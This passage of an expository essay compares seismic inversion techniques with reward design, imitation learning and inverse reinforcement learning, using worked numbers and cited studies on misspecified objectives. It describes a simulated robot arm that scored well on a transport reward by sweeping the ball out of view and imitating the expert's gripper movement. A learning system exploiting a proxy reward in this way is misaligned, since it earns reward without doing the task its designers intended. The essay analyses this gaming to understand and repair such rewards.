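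For the field test, Mu and colleagues used recordings of 116 airgun shots off north-western Australia, keeping only frequencies below 10 Hz. False structures were visible after 200 and 500 iterations but gone after 2,000, when the velocities closely matched a log from one well. This run used Adam, random subsets of shots and a misfit based on the correlation between traces, which doesn't compare their amplitudes directly. It doesn't show that large steps alone would have been enough with the ordinary misfit, which is based on the difference between traces.

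The paper concludes that the approach works with any misfit function, but its experiments cover only three, two of them only with Adam. Its artificial recordings came from the same kind of wave equation as the predictions, so the forward model was exact. It has no matching runs with a line search to show how much the large steps contributed. The step length also had to be chosen by hand, within a range of 10,000 to 100,000 for plain descent and 1 to 200 for Adam.

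The misfit was also a poor guide to progress. On the simplest map, it became quite large after about 10,000 iterations of plain descent, while the velocity error kept falling. Someone watching only the misfit might have stopped the run at that point.

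## Which of these remedies fail when the objective itself is wrong?

A seismic remedy that only improves the search can do harm when the objective is wrong, because it takes training to the wrong solution more reliably. The remedies that can help bring in separate knowledge of the right answer, as a well log does. How far each one carries over to machine learning depends on four things that seismic inversion takes for granted in the ideal case:

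- The recordings fix the target, because the right map must reproduce them.
- With exact physics and no noise, the true map has a misfit of zero.
- Different misfits therefore have a minimum in common at the true map, so a geophysicist can swap one for another.
- The recordings stay the same however the current guess changes.

Replacing the misfit is safe only if the new misfit is zero for identical recordings and no others. Engquist and Yang prove this for their transport misfit if the conversion of traces into densities is one-to-one. Squaring is not one-to-one, so the misfit between a trace and its upside-down copy would be zero.

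Machine learning meets these conditions to different degrees, depending on where the proxy comes from.

| Condition | Labelled examples | Demonstrations | Written or learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fix the target | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| The right solution scores perfectly | If the labels are right and the model can fit them | If the agent can reproduce them | Usually unknown |
| Different proxies share that solution | If a perfect fit exists and is unique | If an exact match exists and is unique | Usually not |
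| Data stay fixed during training | Yes | The demonstrations do, but the agent's attempts change | Not if the policy collects its own |

The student networks that copied a teacher could score perfectly. In the ten-point example, no single weight could fit all the points, and the hinge loss and the sigmoid loss were lowest at weights of opposite sign.

Someone writing a formula to score helicopter landings has no recording of the ideal landing to match it to. A reward model is trained on human comparisons, but these record only which of two answers a person preferred. Two reward models can therefore fit the same comparisons and still give their highest scores to different answers.

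Reinforcement learning also breaks the last condition, because the policy affects which data are collected. A policy that never picks up a ball collects no data about carrying one, whereas geophysicists compare every map with the same recordings, so even a bad map produces a full set of errors to learn from. Learning from stored data is an exception. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (2023) assigns rewards to existing trajectories according to their distance from an expert's, so the data do not depend on the policy being trained.

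### A timing error in every recording

Take the earlier wave, which travels 4 km in 2 s, but suppose that a faulty clock makes every recording 0.05 s late. Let τ be the predicted arrival time minus the true one. The least-squares misfit for a steady wave of frequency f is proportional to

1 − cos(2πf(τ − 0.05))

and the optimal-transport misfit for a pulse is

(τ − 0.05)²

Both are lowest at τ = 0.05 s, which corresponds to a velocity of 1.95 km/s instead of 2 km/s. Convexity only makes descent more likely to reach that value. The table shows where descent ends for a 5 Hz wave and the resulting velocity, including a case with a larger clock error.

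| Clock error | Starting τ | Least squares | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.13 s | 0.05 s (1.95 km/s) | 0.05 s (1.95 km/s) |
| 0.05 s | 0.18 s | 0.25 s (1.78 km/s) | 0.05 s (1.95 km/s) |
| 0.15 s | 0 s | −0.05 s (2.05 km/s) | 0.15 s (1.86 km/s) |

With the small clock error, the convex misfit is never worse than least squares and sometimes much better, because cycle skipping causes more error than the clock does. With the larger clock error, a least-squares run that starts at the true velocity stops at a false minimum close to where it began. The convex misfit has no false minimum, so a run from the same start continues all the way to the wrong velocity.

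In inversion, a second receiver can reveal the fault. At 2 km, the wave should arrive after 1 s. With a clock error of 0.05 s, the recorded times are 1.05 s at this receiver and 2.05 s at the first. No single velocity fits both times, and the best compromise, 1.94 km/s, predicts 1.03 and 2.06 s. The remaining misfit shows that something is wrong with the physics or the data. If the geophysicist adds an unknown clock error to the forward model, the two times give a velocity of exactly 2 km/s and a clock error of exactly 0.05 s.

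Designers can seldom check a written reward against an expected value, because nobody knows in advance how much reward the intended behaviour should earn. A run can therefore end with a high reward and no sign that the objective is wrong. Designers need outside evidence, such as a better answer whose reward they can compare with that of the run's answer, as in Ng's test.

### Wrong physics and several good fits

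Real inversions do not meet the ideal conditions either. Engquist and Yang name noise, errors in the assumed source, and rock properties that a simple wave equation leaves out, such as energy absorption. But most of their tests use the same simulator to produce both the "recordings" and the predictions.

A more realistic version of one test on the Marmousi map added noise to the recordings and used an estimated source instead of the exact one. Optimal transport still recovered most of the structures, though with less detail and some errors in the shallow rock. The least-squares map got worse, but least squares had already ended in a false minimum with perfect data, so this comparison does not show how noise affects least squares when it starts in the right basin.

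Yang and colleagues explain why random noise affects optimal transport less than least squares. Noise makes some of the mass travel further and some less far, so the effects largely cancel. If the noise averages zero, its expected effect on the squared distance shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples in the trace, while its effect on least squares doesn't shrink as N grows. But a clock error moves all the mass the same way, so more samples do not help.

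A small misfit can also accompany a poor map. In another test by Engquist and Yang, waves travel at 2 km/s in an upper layer of rock and at 4 km/s below it. The starting map has the right velocity only in the upper layer, and no wave returns from inside the lower one. The misfit fell almost to zero with both least squares and optimal transport. With least squares, the total error in the map hardly changed in 260 iterations, while optimal transport recovered most of the lower layer's velocity.

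The remaining errors here were faint reflections, and least squares was not in a false minimum. A difference of relative size ε adds on the order of ε² to the least-squares misfit but ε to the transport misfit. Ignoring constants, a 1 per cent difference adds 0.0001 to the first and 0.01 to the second. Swapping the misfit helped because both misfits are zero at the true map and differ only in how much weight they give to the remaining errors.

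If the recordings are noisy, such faint differences may be impossible to detect, and several maps then fit equally well. Yang and colleagues call the inversion ill-posed for this kind of reason, and suggest using a range of frequencies or adding terms that favour plausible maps. Geophysicists also work with an imperfect proxy, so their problem differs from reward design in degree. They can often model the proxy's errors and check them against other measurements.

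### Matching a demonstration

Imitation learning, which trains an agent to reproduce an expert's behaviour, is the closest case to seismic inversion because there is a recording to match. In the version based on optimal transport, the frames of the agent's attempt and those of the demonstration take the place of the two piles of sand. Let d(t, j) be the distance between the agent's frame t and the expert's frame j, and let μ(t, j) be the amount of sand moved between them. The algorithm chooses μ to minimise

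Σ d(t, j) μ(t, j)

with every frame in a sequence carrying the same weight. The reward for frame t is minus its share of this cost.

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) explains the appeal of the transport cost. Many older methods compare how often the agent and the expert visit each state. Early in training, the agent may visit only states that the expert never visited, so the comparison gives almost no gradient. The transport cost still measures how far apart the two sets of states are. Least squares has a similar plateau when seismic pulses do not overlap.

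The method can work very well. In *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) taught a simulated humanoid to run using only every twentieth step of a single demonstration. Its average score was above 7,000, where 5,000 corresponds to standing. Across six simulated bodies, the method's final results were better than a leading rival's on four, similar on one and worse on one. The conditions were close to those of an ideal inversion because the expert was an agent trained in the same environment, so the learner could in principle reproduce its behaviour.

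The distance d is a further assumption. Dadashi and colleagues defined it by hand for the walking and running tasks and learned it from images for a task with a robot hand. According to Zhu and colleagues, transport methods can fail because of modelling choices such as a badly chosen distance or a matching that ignores the order of events. The seismic misfit accounts for order automatically because sand moves along the time axis, but in imitation it moves between states or images, and the basic method does not use the time at which each one occurred.

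If the expert visits A, then B, then C, and the agent visits them in reverse order, every frame still has an exact match and the cost is zero. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task with this fault and shows that two common repairs introduce new faults.

| Which frames may match | Wrong behaviour that can score as well as the right one, or better |
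|---|---|
| Any | Reaching the subgoals in reverse order |
| Only in order, with any number of frames per subgoal | Waiting at an early subgoal until almost the end |
| Only at similar times | Moving too slowly to reach the later subgoals |

Matching the demonstration at similar times fails when the agent needs a different pace, for example because the expert paused before picking up a tool. A better optimiser cannot correct any of these faults, because the wrong behaviour already gets at least as much reward as the right one.

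Huey and colleagues therefore changed what the reward measures. Let P(t, j) be an estimate, between 0 and 1, of whether the agent is at subgoal j at time t. They calculate how well it has covered the first j subgoals in order as

C(t, j) = the larger of C(t − 1, j) and C(t, j − 1) × P(t, j)

A subgoal reached too early adds little, because the coverage of the previous subgoals is still near zero. The reward at each moment is the coverage of all subgoals before the last, multiplied by P for the last subgoal, so the agent must also stay at the last subgoal at the end. On ten simulated tasks with mistimed demonstrations, average returns rose to 0.50 of the expert's, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method.

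This repair corrects the order but brings back local optima, in which an agent may cover most subgoals quickly and one vital subgoal badly. Huey and colleagues therefore train first on the reward that matches frames at similar times, which pushes the agent to spend equal time on each subgoal. They then switch to the repaired reward. On a button-pressing task, the return was 0.62 with this first stage and 0.45 without it, though the standard error of the lower figure is 0.11. A proxy with the wrong optimum can therefore be useful early in training if a better proxy replaces it later.

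### Early steps first

A transport reward can also trap an agent when the behavior that maximizes it is correct. In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a basketball and drop it in a basket. The arm instead learned to sweep the ball out of the camera's view and move its empty gripper to the basket, imitating the movement of the expert's gripper. In some attempts it lifted the ball but then dropped it or failed to carry it, so the later frames matched the demonstration poorly.

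Suppose that sweeping has a loss of 1 in the early steps and 1 in the later ones, while lifting and then dropping the ball has a loss of 0 early and 5 later. Completing the full task has zero loss, so it is the best solution. But lifting and dropping the ball has a total loss of 5, compared with 2 for sweeping, so training moves away from lifting, which the full task requires.

Liu and colleagues begin with a low discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. If the later steps count for only a fifth, sweeping costs 1.2 and lifting costs 1, so the arm learns to lift. Once the arm can follow the first k steps of a demonstration, the method sets

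γ = 0.2^(1/k)

so that a reward k steps ahead counts for a fifth. This gives γ = 0.85 after 10 steps and 0.98 after 100. To measure progress, the method finds the expert's most similar frame for each of the agent's frames and checks how far these follow the expert's order.

With eight random seeds per task, this schedule gave the best final success rate on seven of nine tasks and faster learning on eight. It also outperformed fixed discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99. Liu and colleagues compare their schedule with curriculum learning, which moves from easy tasks to hard ones. The schedule is also the nearest counterpart to fitting low seismic frequencies first, although that parallel is an inference from the two literatures.

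### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward behind an agent's behaviour and trains a new agent on that reward, instead of copying the behaviour directly. Inferring the reward is an inverse problem in which the reward is the hidden cause, the behaviour is the measurement, and the forward model is an assumption about how an agent with a given reward acts. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) connects this approach with optimal transport by using Kantorovich potentials from the transport problem as the reward.

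Even perfect observation of behaviour leaves the reward uncertain. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that infinitely many rewards produce exactly the behaviour seen in a single task. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In an example from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), four states could have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two sets of rewards differ only in their units and starting level, so they lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

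Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly what remains uncertain about the reward under the usual forward models. One such model assumes that the agent chooses actions with softmax probabilities based on their long-term value. Under this model, two rewards produce the same policy only if they differ by potential-based shaping and by a redistribution of reward among the possible next states that leaves each action's average unchanged. Neither difference matters if the model is right and the new agent acts in the same environment, because the inferred reward then ranks all policies as the true one does. A forward model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can recover the best policies but usually not the ranking of the others.

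The ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the only alternative earns 0. The action is worth 1 on average if both states give a reward of 1, but also if A gives 1,001 and B gives −999, so we cannot tell these two reward functions apart by observing behaviour. If the probability of A drops to 0.49, the action is still worth 1 under the first reward function but −19 under the second.

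Skalse and Abate prove that, however slightly the environment changes, a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly in the original environment can be as far as possible from the true reward in the new one (a distance of 1 on their scale from 0 to 1). The same is true of any change in the discount factor, as long as actions affect what happens next. These are worst cases. A preference for small rewards would rule out 1,001 and −999, but that preference is a further assumption.

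A faulty forward model causes similar trouble. If its transition probabilities are slightly wrong, the error in the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, the level at which the inferred and true rewards are nearly unrelated. An error in the assumed randomness of a softmax agent is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate also show that opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. An agent that gets 0.001 for choosing A and nothing for B might choose A 50.025 per cent of the time, while an agent with the opposite reward might choose it 49.975 per cent of the time. They caution that their proof relies on such tiny rewards, which real agents are unlikely to have.

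More varied observations can reduce ambiguity about the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, in a setting where actions have linear effects and rewards are quadratic, observing two optimal agents with the same reward but different discount rates is enough to determine that reward.

### Remedy by remedy

The pairings in the table and the judgments about how far each remedy applies when the objective is wrong are inferences from the two literatures. The experiments above show narrower points, such as the faults of particular transport rewards and the benefit of learning early steps first.

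| Seismic remedy | Nearest counterpart | What it needs | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies first | Early steps first, or partial credit before full credit | The early stage leads towards the right solution, and the final stage has it as its best point | Partly |
| Convex misfit | Convex surrogate losses and transport rewards | A perfect fit exists, and only the right solution achieves it | Partly with labels or demonstrations, not at all with a wrong reward |
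| Extended model | Value estimates with a penalty for violating the Bellman equation | The equation and the rewards in it are right | Partly for estimating values, not at all for correcting a reward |
| Prior knowledge | KL penalties, weight penalties and human examples | The prior adds accurate information about the true objective | Fully if it does, otherwise partly |
| Large steps | Large steps | The right solution lies in a wide valley | Fully as a search method, not at all as a repair |

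Fitting low frequencies first works because waves of 3 Hz and 15 Hz travel through the same rock, so both stages have the same right answer. Partial credit doesn't guarantee this, since it can lead a language model to learn only the easier instruction. Both methods give a wrong answer if the objective in the final stage is wrong, as in the double well.

Minimizing a convex measure of misfit serves the true goal best when the model can fit its target perfectly and a perfect fit would achieve that goal. Supervised learning comes close to meeting these conditions when the model can fit the labels, as does imitation learning when the expert has the same body as the learner. A hand-written reward provides no target to fit, and convexity cannot supply one.

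Extended models depend on the equation they eventually enforce. In the earlier example, with m × u = 6 and a recording of u = 2, the method approached m = 3. If the correct equation is m × u = 5, the right answer is 2.5, but the method still approaches 3. The Bellman equation has the same limitation, because it defines the values that follow from a reward, whether the reward is good or bad.

Prior knowledge is the exception because it can correct the objective itself. With the clock error of 0.05 s, both misfits favour 1.95 km/s. A well log that puts the velocity between 1.98 and 2.02 km/s moves the best permitted answer to 1.98 km/s, even though the recordings still contain the clock error. A KL penalty works in the same way but usually adds weaker information, because the starting model's behaviour is not a measurement of what the designer wants.

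Large steps can be used without knowing what the objective means, so they are the easiest remedy to apply to other problems, but they do the least to correct a wrong objective. With the clock error of 0.15 s and a short 5 Hz pulse, least squares starting from the true velocity stops in a false minimum at about 2.03 km/s. Steps large enough to escape that minimum can take the run to the best fit, at 1.86 km/s.
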